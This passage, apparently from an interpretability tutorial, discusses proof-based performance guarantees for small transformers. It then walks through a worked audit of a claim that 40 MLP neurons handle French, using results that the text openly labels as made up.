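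This research program has not yet produced a working guarantee. Greenspan and colleagues propose to develop a toy model and a general tool, and they accept that guarantees proved in ideal cases may weaken in real networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves narrower guarantees, which bound the accuracy of small transformers. Some of its proofs replace a matrix with its leading singular component, and the bound is tighter the closer the matrix is to that component.

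For a larger model, an analyst can change the discarded part and measure the largest effect on X. The analyst should search for damaging changes as well as try random ones. Even then, the test can disprove separation of scales but not prove it.

### Auditing a claim about French

Suppose an analyst clusters the 8,192 neurons of one MLP layer by how their activations correlate on encyclopedia articles in ten languages. One cluster of 40 neurons is active mainly on French, and the analyst concludes that these neurons handle French. The claim and all the results below are made up.

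| Check | Made-up result | What would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Name the claim | "These 40 neurons identify French better than other groups of 40. Fixing them at their means raises the loss by at least 0.3 nats on French and at most 0.03 on other text." | No measurement could contradict it |
| Rotated axes | A linear readout from the cluster makes errors on 1% of new sentences; the best cluster of 40 rotated axes gives 8% | Rotated clusters do as well |
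| Random neurons | Readouts from random groups of 40 make errors on 10% | Random groups do as well |
| Cutoff and seed | At least 35 of the 40 stay together with 150 to 250 clusters and ten seeds | The French neurons scatter across clusters |
| Intervention | Loss rises by 0.42 on French and 0.02 on the other languages; random groups raise it by 0.01 on French | French barely suffers, other languages suffer too, or random groups do similar damage |
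| New data | Loss rises by 0.38 on French film subtitles and 0.25 on English medicine leaflets | The effect on French disappears, or other text suffers |

The claim fails the last check because several of the neurons also respond to drug names, which were too rare in the encyclopedia articles to affect the clusters or the average loss. Deleting these neurons to remove French from the model would also damage its handling of English medical text. The analyst can still claim that, on encyclopedia articles, the model needs them to predict French but not the other nine languages.
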